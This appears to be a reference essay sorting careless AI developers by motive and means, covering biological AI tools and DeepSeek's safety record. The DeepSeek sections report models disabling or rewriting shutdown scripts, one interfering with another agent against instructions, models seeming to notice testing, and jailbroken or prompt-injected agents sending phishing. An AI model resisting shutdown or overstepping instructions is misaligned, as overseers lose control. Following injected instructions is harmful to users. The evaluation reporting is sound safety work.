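# Kinds of careless and hostile AI developers, and which matter most for catastrophic risk

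## What makes a developer one of the least careful, and how such developers can be sorted

A few large AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, guard them against theft and publish rules for when to hold one back. Many other developers do little of this, and some deliberately undo other developers' precautions. The careless tail consists of the developers and modifiers of AI systems who take the fewest precautions, whatever their reason. It includes both a university group with no money for testing and a criminal who sells a fraud tool. They have little else in common, but either could release a dangerous system after everyone else had declined to.

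### Why one careless developer can set the risk for everyone

In economics, a weakest-link problem is one where the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone. Hirshleifer's classic example, cited in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, is an island whose residents build dykes against flooding. The sea comes in at the lowest dyke, however high the others are. Some AI risks are also weakest-link problems. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and one public release would be enough for someone to do so. If nine developers kept such a model private and a tenth posted it online, the nine would have protected nobody. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

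The least careful developer matters most only among those whose systems are capable enough to do serious damage. Many harms also add up gradually, such as a thousand small frauds, and for those the typical developer matters more than the least careful one. Careful developers' work still helps, since good models can help defenders find and fix weaknesses, but how much it helps is unclear. In computer security, an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders must cover every opening, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling of experts that leans towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The weakest-link idea applies fully only when a single release or accident is enough to cause the harm, and in those cases the chance that some developer fails rises with the number of capable developers.

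On the island, a resident who wants to stay dry has a strong reason to raise a dyke that is lower than the neighbours', because nobody else's effort can make up for it. AI developers have much less of this incentive. Safety work takes a developer's money and time, but everyone benefits. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can lead companies and countries to free-ride, underinvesting in safety because they benefit from what others provide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the same pressure on any developer that slows down alone.

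Those experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. When they imagined companies and governments adopting cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10%. These figures are judgements. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused either a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, so the figures are not estimates of mass death.

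Free-riding only partly explains why some developers are among the least careful. Some have never heard of the danger, and others want a catastrophe. The right remedy therefore depends on who the least careful developer is. A grant might fix the problem if the developer lacks money for precautions, but would make it worse if the developer wants to kill people.

### Training a model, modifying one and using one

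An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time. Most companies that build frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

The difference matters most after something goes wrong, when the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters, cut off a customer or switch the system off. As Zhang stresses, the developer can do none of this once strangers have copies of the weights, and people who download them can remove the safety behaviour in private. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year, according to the research institute Epoch AI. In OpenAI's own tests in August 2025, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage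 points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

Someone can train a model from scratch, modify an existing one, or use a finished one, and the costs differ widely. Training a frontier model is the most expensive. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model is cheap, with a computing cost that the same report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The cost of modifying a model falls between the two. This involves fine-tuning, which means training existing weights a little further on chosen examples, and it can add a skill or remove a refusal. Zhang estimates that buying a dedicated computing cluster for this work costs between $50,000 and $1 million, and that large-scale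 malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million.

The least careful developers therefore include many who modify models they could never have trained themselves. Someone who only types questions into a chatbot is a user, not a developer, although that person may be the one who does the harm. Theft makes developers harder to sort, because one that is cautious about releases can still let a model spread through poor security. By 2024 a leading model had leaked beyond recovery at least once, and perhaps twice by RAND's count.

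A developer's carelessness can lead to catastrophe through either misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its operators did not intend and that the operators cannot stop in time. Outsiders need access to a system to misuse it, which is why open weights feature prominently in discussions of such misuse. Loss of control can begin on a developer's own servers, even if no outsider has used the model and the staff mean well.

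### Sorting by intention: the TASRA decision tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, present the best-developed way of sorting AI harms by what the AI's creators had in mind. They borrow fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Their tree starts with a case where AI has harmed a whole society, then branches on up to five yes-or-no questions about the creators.

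It first sorts harms by whether one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, was primarily accountable for the technology. If there was none, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Its real example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. In its fictional example, companies automate their management to keep up with rivals, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster. Eventually a self-sufficient "production web" of firms uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Each step is profitable at the time, and when the danger becomes plain, people depend on the web too heavily to stop it, so they lose control without any single careless developer being responsible.

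Where one group is accountable, the next branch of the tree depends on whether that group expected a major impact on society. If it didn't, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one story, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks. If the group expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". In the story for this type, an email assistant earns more approval when it makes its users nervous, and so gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another.

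If creators foresaw a substantial risk but did not intend harm, the harm is Type 4, willful indifference. For example, a company's automated testing draws in users by creating problems for them, and the company keeps putting off changing this profitable strategy even though some employees object. If the creators did intend harm, the type depends on whether they acted mainly for a state. Harm by criminals and terrorists is Type 5, criminal weaponization, and harm by governments is Type 6, state weaponization.

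Critch and Russell's decision tree classifies every case because each question has only two answers. They admit that this is easy to achieve. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. A taxonomy is useful if it helps people identify new risks or remedies, and by that test the tree has gaps when applied to careless developers. The table shows how five kinds of developer fit the tree, with criminals divided into two groups by what they want.

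| Kind | What defines it | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced developer | Would take a precaution if it had the money, staff or knowledge | Type 2 or 3 if it did not foresee the harm, Type 4 if it did |
| Negligent developer | Could afford a reasonable precaution and does not take it | Type 4 if it foresaw the harm, otherwise Type 2 or 3 |
| Ideological opponent | Holds that a safety measure is itself wrong or harmful, and omits or removes it for that reason | Type 3 or 4, with no leaf of its own |
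| Criminal: profit-seeking | Uses or adapts AI to break the law for money, with no interest in mass death | Type 5 |
| Criminal: mass-casualty actor | A group or individual outside government that wants to kill very large numbers of people | Type 5 |
| State programme | AI or weapons work done by or for a government, under that government's goals and secrecy | Type 6 if it intends harm, otherwise Type 2, 3 or 4 |

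The tree classifies some developers awkwardly. It puts a laboratory that sees a danger but cannot afford to test for it under "willful indifference", alongside a rich company that did not bother to test, because it sorts developers by foresight and not by means. It puts an extortionist in the same category as someone who wants to start a plague. And because it separates states from other developers only after sorting by intent, it groups a secret government laboratory that has poor containment with careless companies.

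The ideological opponent fits Critch and Russell's types worst. An example is a programmer who regards a model's built-in refusals as censorship, strips them from an open-weight model and reposts it. One person is accountable and hopes for a large impact. If the programmer doesn't expect a substantial risk, the case belongs to Type 3, with well-meaning people who made a mistake. If the programmer does expect one but thinks it is more dangerous to let a few companies decide what anyone may ask, the case belongs to Type 4, which describes harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Neither description suits someone who removed the safeguard on purpose and considers that a public service. The Type 4 remedies don't suit this case either. Critch and Russell recommend audits and industry norms, partly because a profitable company may reform only if outsiders might expose it, but exposure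 would not deter a programmer who has already published everything and is proud of it.

Yampolskiy's older list of people likely to build harmful AI on purpose, given in 2016 in *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, comes closer on this point. Alongside militaries, corporations, hackers and doomsday cults, it includes "AI-risk deniers", who try to prove their case and make errors in the attempt. But many people who object to a particular safeguard accept that AI is dangerous, so they aren't deniers. A list of identities can also be extended indefinitely, and it gives no procedure for classifying someone new.

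### Sorting by capacity: six attributes and five tiers

Classifying actors by their intentions leaves out what they are able to do. Zhang proposes describing anyone who might misuse a model by six attributes, each with four or five levels, rather than by identity.

Technical sophistication ranges roughly from using a model to modifying one. The lowest level is people who type prompts into an existing interface, followed by those who run a model on machines they control, those who build automated workflows around it, experts who alter the weights, and pioneers who extend what the field can do. Domain knowledge means expertise in the harmful subject, such as virology or hacking, apart from anything the AI supplies. Organisation ranges from a lone actor or small cluster to an institution of a hundred or more people that keeps its knowledge when members leave. Infrastructure ranges from publicly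 available resources to large facilities such as high-containment laboratories. Funding ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time horizon from less than a day to more than six months.

Keeping the attributes separate is useful when an actor is strong in one and weak in another. One of Zhang's two worked profiles is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone for months with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals with more money and better technical skills, who know little about their target and want a payoff within a week. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide the difference in uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI system than without it. The student already knows the biology and would gain mainly from help with planning, while the gang would gain from help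 with what it doesn't know. Zhang's coding is slightly imprecise. The student has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots but gets the level for people who run models themselves, which suggests that two raters might not agree.

Companies have so far been much vaguer about who might misuse their models. A frontier safety framework sets out how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Zhang read the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of the people they feared might use their models for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Magic, a small AI company, was among the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms,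 and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not made such disclosures, although an open-weight release cannot be withdrawn. A test showing that a model is safe in a novice's hands is little evidence that it is safe in a trained virologist's, so readers cannot judge a company's assurance without knowing which of the two it had in mind.

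RAND's simpler approach puts all attackers on one scale. The scale was meant to help companies protect their model weights from theft, so its tiers measure an attacker's capacity to mount an operation against a company, not to build a weapon or train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the tier definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

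| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
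| 4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, with state support | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The third tier includes crime syndicates, terrorist groups and angry employees because defending against any of them takes a comparable investment, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain. But a scale of capacity leaves out how differently they would use stolen weights. A syndicate would probably try to make money and terrorists would probably try to harm people, while an employee might just post the weights online.

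Judging the danger an actor poses requires knowing both its capacity, which limits what it can do, and its motive, which is the better guide to what it will do within those limits. Counting everyone who wishes for mass death overstates the danger, because most such people have few resources. Zhang sets his levels of money using a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, which found that nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's terms. The danger is also overstated if everyone with a large computing cluster is counted, since most of them want to sell software. For developers, capacity and motive are also hard to separate, because whether a skipped test was negligence depends on whether the developer could have paid for it.

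### A sorting procedure

This reference's own procedure, given below, sorts developers by motive and by what they could afford. A profile of the kind Zhang proposes can then record the rest of their capacity. The procedure consists of five questions, all answered in order, and a later answer overrules an earlier one.

1. Did the developer know of the risk? If it did not, and lacked the staff or knowledge to find out, it is under-resourced. If it could easily have found out, treat it as though it knew.
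2. Could it afford the precaution? A developer that knew and could not pay is under-resourced. One that could pay and did nothing is negligent.
3. Does it reject the precaution? A developer that would refuse even a free one, because it thinks the measure wrong or harmful, is an ideological opponent, rich or poor.
4. Does it want harm, as an end or as a means? If so it is a criminal: profit-seeking if the aim is money, a mass-casualty actor if the aim is death on a huge scale.
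5. Does it act for a state? If so it is a state programme, whatever the earlier answers.

Later answers take precedence because they make the earlier remedies irrelevant. Subsidizing a test won't sway someone who objects to it, and arguments about censorship won't sway an extortionist. The procedure misses some people, such as a stalker who wants neither money nor mass death, but they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

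Marlpit Labs, an invented start-up with four employees and $40,000 in the bank, is an example of an under-resourced developer. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on chemistry papers so that it can plan laboratory work, and posts the result for anyone to use. The fine-tuning has also removed the model's tendency to refuse questions about nerve agents. Nobody at Marlpit knew this could happen or had the background to check.

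Marlpit is negligent if an email shows that an outside chemist warned the founders of exactly this two weeks before the release and offered to run a test for free, and that they declined because they did not want to move the launch date. If the founders had also written a blog post months earlier calling refusals a form of censorship and promising to strip out any that survived, Marlpit is an ideological opponent, and the free test would not have made a difference. If an invoice also shows that the company built a private version for a gang of poisoners and extortionists, knowing what they wanted it for, Marlpit is a profit-seeking criminal. If the gang is a front for a defence ministry that paid for the work and set the specification, Marlpit is part of a state programme.

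Marlpit posts the same file in every version of the story, and a stranger who downloads it poses the same danger. The versions differ in what might have kept the file off the internet. A few hours of an expert's time could have been enough for the founders who knew nothing. The founders in a hurry needed a legal duty to test, and those working for a ministry might have responded only to pressure from another government.

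Real cases are harder to sort, because outsiders can usually see that a precaution is missing but have to guess why. A developer can also fit two kinds at once. A small team may be short of money and also think the safety test is silly, and its members may not know which reason decided the matter. Other developers change kinds over time. An under-resourced company that raises a large sum from investors and keeps skipping the same test becomes negligent.

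## Developers short of money and expertise: university builders of biological AI models

University groups that build AI models for biology look like the clearest real example of under-resourced developers. They tend to be small, almost none of their models have safeguards, and a few could help someone make a virus more dangerous. It is less obvious that a lack of money or knowledge explains the missing safeguards.

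### What biological AI models predict and design

Biological AI models learn from the sequences and structures of living things, such as those of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. Biologists write this order as a string of letters. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the folded shape from the string, and other models estimate how a mutation would change a protein's behaviour. Design models produce new strings, ideally for proteins with a function the user has asked for. One design model, ProGen, generated working enzymes that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

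Genome models do something similar with DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes an "autocomplete" test, in which researchers gave a model called Evo part of a common microbial gene and had it fill in the rest. Scientists have since used Evo and its successor, Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that 16 of the 285 designs they synthesised worked. Nobody has yet published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

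Many of these abilities can be used for both defence and attack. During the Covid pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity, which helps vaccine makers but could also help someone trying to make a more dangerous virus. Nearly all the danger comes from misuse, because a model that completes sequences does not act on its own. Loss of control becomes relevant when an autonomous AI agent uses such a model as a tool, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that agents can now do this.

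### Why small teams can build them

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in 2026, catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built the vast majority of those with a known developer, although the catalogue covers little of what drug companies build privately.

Training can be very cheap. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used, which are available for only some of the models, range from about a day on one graphics processor to a run costing millions of dollars. Most of the models are small by current standards. Much of the data is public, including the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that supplied data for 159 of the models. Teams also save effort by fine-tuning existing models. They built 253 of the models this way, 58 of them from a single protein model, ESM-2.

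Small teams are also at less of a disadvantage here than with chatbots. Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data holds these models back more than a lack of computing power. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks. A group with an unusually good dataset on one narrow problem can therefore produce the best tool for it. Companies do lead, however, among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable for their citations, journal or developers' standing.

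### Why chatbot safeguards do not carry over

Companies guard chatbots against misuse mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests and by filtering what users type and what the model answers. Both methods rely on language. A request in English usually reveals something about its purpose, but the user of a protein model may submit only a string of letters, and a vaccine researcher and a poisoner could submit the same one. The model's output is another string, and finding out whether it is dangerous may take laboratory work. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) argues that safety rules built around refusals and content moderation do not fit tools that work directly on genes and proteins.

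Filters also need a server that the developer controls, but university groups often publish their models as files. Epoch AI found that 58% of the models come with public code for running them, and that 3.8% are available only through a programming interface. Among the few biology-specific models that have any safeguard, 6% filter requests or answers during use, compared with 95% of the frontier language models that have any safeguard.

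Some governments and companies decide which models to scrutinise by how much computing was used to train them. That test misses biological models, because even the largest are trained with about a hundredth of the computing used for frontier models. Halstead concludes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

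### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to find the dangerous models is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and predicting pathogens' properties. It found 890 tools by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 by targeted searches, for a total of 1,131, though Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. Of these, 367 seemed like they might be at the frontier of capability, and the team picked 57 for detailed assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and potential misuses.

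The assessors scored each of the 57 tools on the abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available the tool was, then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools, or 23%, were rated "Red", the highest level of concern. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

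Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability counts towards the rating and so pushes open tools into the red band, which means this figure does not show that dangerous tools are more open than harmless ones. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between openness and dangerous abilities alone, which is a better comparison. This is still troubling, because if developers had been holding back their most dangerous tools, those tools would have been less accessible than the rest.

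The index is a screening exercise. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools in greater depth, and Aharony points out that a catalogue entry does not necessarily show what a model enables its users to do. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026) that the index also withholds the names of the 57 tools. This avoids giving attackers a list of tools to look for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the 13 came from poor university groups and how many from wealthy institutes or companies. RAND is now building a continuously updated successor, which will include a calculator for developers to assess their own models.

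### How many models have any safeguard

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the 1,196 models it counted. The count includes leading chatbots, because they know a great deal of biology, and 95% of those have safeguards. Among the other models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 of roughly 1,170. In its previous count of just over 360 models, described in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Epoch AI also found safeguards in fewer than 3%.

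The true share could be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used language models to extract the details from papers, and people then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. These checks would catch safeguards reported by mistake, but not those that the language models missed or that the papers never mentioned. However, Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

Most of these models may not need safeguards. Even among the 57 leading tools in the Global Risk Index, about half were rated as needing no immediate action, and the typical model in Epoch AI's catalogue is more modest than those. The concern is dangerous models without safeguards. Their number is not public, because RAND and its partner withhold the names of the tools they rated, and Epoch AI removes the safeguard details from the public version of its database.

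### Evo 2: leaving data out of training

The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California that built the AI model Evo 2 with the chip company Nvidia, took one of the few biology-specific precautions. Before training, Evo 2's developers removed the genomes of viruses that can infect human cells, which should make the model bad at writing such viruses. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from every domain of life. Its developers released nearly everything, including the weights, the training code and the data, as Asimov Press reported in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*.

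The exclusion had the intended effect on the model as released. When researchers prompted Evo 2 to generate human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes how removing the sequences also weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, which a virologist working on a vaccine would want. Leaving the sequences out added almost nothing to the cost of computing.

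Researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the released model further, so the exclusion alone does not stop a skilled user. Epoch AI makes the same point about any open-weight model whose developer filters its data. The exclusion still stops anyone who can only run the model as released. It would protect far more if the Arc Institute had also kept the weights private, but the institute wanted scientists everywhere to have them.

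### Money, expertise or expectation

Evo 2's developers, who took the best-known precaution in the field, were not short of money, so their example is weak evidence of what a small group could manage. How hard safety work is for a small team depends on the precaution. A written risk assessment might take a few days. Filtering the training data needs little extra computing, but someone has to know which sequences to remove. Tests for dangerous abilities need specialists. Aharony writes that few people have the skills, and that those who do are either still training in academia or earning large salaries in industry.

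Controlling access is probably the hardest for a university group, because the work does not end. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes this work as assigning tools to risk levels, setting tiers of access and verifying that users are legitimate. A company can give it to permanent staff, but in a university group the person who built the model may leave when the grant ends, with nobody there to answer applications for access.

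Lack of money could therefore explain why so few groups test their models or control access to them, but not why so few write a risk assessment. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue have one, and 60% of those are chatbots, so about 1% of the biological models do. The more prominent developers do not do much better. About 35% of notable models have a safeguard, but if the leading chatbots all count as notable, perhaps four of the other fifty do. Companies built many of those fifty, and some could surely have paid for more safeguards.

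A lack of expertise explains more. An excellent protein modeller may not know how a weapons specialist would judge the result, and on some points the specialists do not know either. Aharony lists open questions that affect which precautions are worth taking, including how well a model trained without viral sequences can generalise to viruses.

Other teams have considered the risk and decided that no safeguard is necessary. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses and judges its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents two models whose training data included human pathogens. It argues that they pose substantially less risk than a model like Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis and do not write new genomes. The distinction is sensible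 but doesn't settle the matter, since the Global Risk Index gave several tools its highest rating for what they predict.

Both teams at least raised the question. Most papers apparently don't, and little requires researchers to do so. In a short hackathon project, Manlangit and colleagues examined 18 American and British policy instruments and found none that creates an enforceable check on AI-generated protein designs before someone makes physical material. Safeguards are probably missing most often because nobody expects developers to include them, next because developers lack expertise, and third because they lack money.

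The label "under-resourced" therefore fits only some of these developers. It fits a group that had never heard of the danger and had nobody to ask, or one that wanted to control access but lacked the staff to do so. A group that builds a tool for predicting immune escape could learn of the danger in an afternoon of reading. If it then skips even a written assessment, it is closer to negligent. Both kinds of group are trying to help medicine, so their intent does not distinguish them.

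### The scientists' case for openness

Many biologists would not want to restrict access to their models even if someone else paid for it. When a group publishes its model, others can check the results and build on them, as the 253 fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's catalogue show. Laboratories that could never afford to train a large model can use a published one. In the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, Nvidia's Anthony Costa presents the broad release of Evo 2 as a benefit to scientists around the world. Restrictions would also slow the people who develop vaccines and treatments.

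Supporters of openness can also argue that the danger is unproven. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the research on it to be nascent and often speculative. The evidence has grown since then, but making a pathogen still takes laboratory skill and equipment, and Aharony accepts that better designs may add little if those are the real obstacles. (Trials of how much AI helps novices bear on the same question.)

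But open files stay available for good, to attackers as well as researchers. In Axios's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says that open tools and data, including those from academia, worry her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. The case for openness is convincing for most biological models but much weaker for the few with dangerous abilities. Restricting all 13 red tools would not have affected the other 44 in the index. Scientists might accept restricting only the dangerous models, since Aharony expects academics to resist closed models but to be more willing than others to adopt a culture of responsibility.

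### How many developers of this kind there are

The available counts cover models rather than developers, but Epoch AI's catalogue suggests that at least several hundred groups build them, given that one group can release several models and several groups often work on the same one. The Global Risk Index found tools from 76 countries, and its 57 leading tools came from 24. The field is growing quickly, with developers releasing almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

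Far fewer groups have built something dangerous. If red tools were as common among all 367 shortlisted tools as among the 57 assessed, there would be about 84. This estimate is rough because the team chose the 57 for variety, not at random. Some of the 84 would belong to companies or rich institutes, so the estimate suggests dozens of under-resourced developers who matter for catastrophic risk, not thousands. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* adds a wider group of under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who may work with dangerous materials at the edge of normal safety rules. AI may increase their number, and the main worry with them is an accident.

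There seems to be no comparable count of small teams that build general-purpose models, but they probably far outnumber the biology groups. Most of them modify an open-weight model released by a larger company. One advantage they have over the biologists is that their models work in ordinary language and have often already been trained to refuse harmful requests. A team's cheapest useful precaution is therefore to check that its fine-tuning has not removed those refusals.

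## A company that adopted safety rules late: DeepSeek from 2025 to 2026

Small teams often fine-tune open-weight models from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, makes some of the best known. It has far more money and technical skill than a university group. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled a leading American one, and it disclosed very little about the model's dangers. In December 2026 it published rules under which it may withhold the weights of its strongest models. Its actions between those dates are fairly well documented, but its reasons mostly have to be inferred.

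### R1 and the tests of 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was an open-weight model, and its licence set almost no conditions on use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described R1 as competing with OpenAI's o1 across a range of tests. It also noted that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had made public promises about safety.

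DeepSeek's technical report on R1 covered its training and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The researchers mentioned safety training, partly to explain a lower score on a Chinese factual test, where the training had made R1 refuse some questions. They gave no results from tests of whether R1 could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

DeepSeek published some safety results in September 2025, in a paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when DeepSeek's filters screened the conversation. It warned that because R1 reasons well, it could give more workable plans for dangerous acts if someone jailbroke it, which means writing prompts that get a model past its refusals. It also warned that anyone could fine-tune away the safety training of a public model.

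Two weeks later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, released its own comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

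The announcement was openly partisan, and the US commerce secretary used it to declare that American AI "dominates". But the jailbreak gap is too wide to dismiss as spin, and DeepSeek's researchers had already admitted that jailbreaks worked.

### Outside tests in 2026

DeepSeek released a much stronger open-weight model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) rated it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the frontier, but covered only ability and cost. The American research group FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards and found them brittle, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). DeepSeek had still not published a frontier safety framework.

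Two Chinese groups then looked at loss of control as well as misuse. The first was Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In October it ran 34 evaluations of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, through the public interface available to any customer, and it took no money from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interference. Fangcun's researchers concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The drop to 2% supports this explanation, since a model trying to preserve itself would presumably have ignored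 the instruction to allow shutdown.

The second group was Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, which published its tests of the August version of V4 Pro in late November. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance and had no power to review or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The testers compared the model with its April predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI, and ran it with and without additional filters.

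In relevant cases, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. The filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, most of all in biology. A company that runs V4 Pro on its own computers gets none of this protection unless it adds filters itself.

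But the August version was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work when they lacked the knowledge to do so themselves.

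Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested, so the shutdown figures are a poor guide to how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Concordia only sent prompts and read the answers. Its results therefore don't show how dangerous V4 Pro becomes once someone fine-tunes the weights to remove refusals.

### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December, about a week after Concordia's results came out, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on "systemic risk". ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account in English. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, which it says help research and let defenders run models on their own machines.

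DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer each model online, through its website and API, and whether to publish the model's weights. Approval to offer a model online does not cover publishing its weights, which makes sense because DeepSeek cannot recall weights once they are published.

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, lists three kinds of evaluation: what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the precautions work. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, illustrates the second kind with deception. A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to poses a different risk from one that also tends to deceive them.

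DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers in each risk area.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
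| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, precautions against the risks found, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

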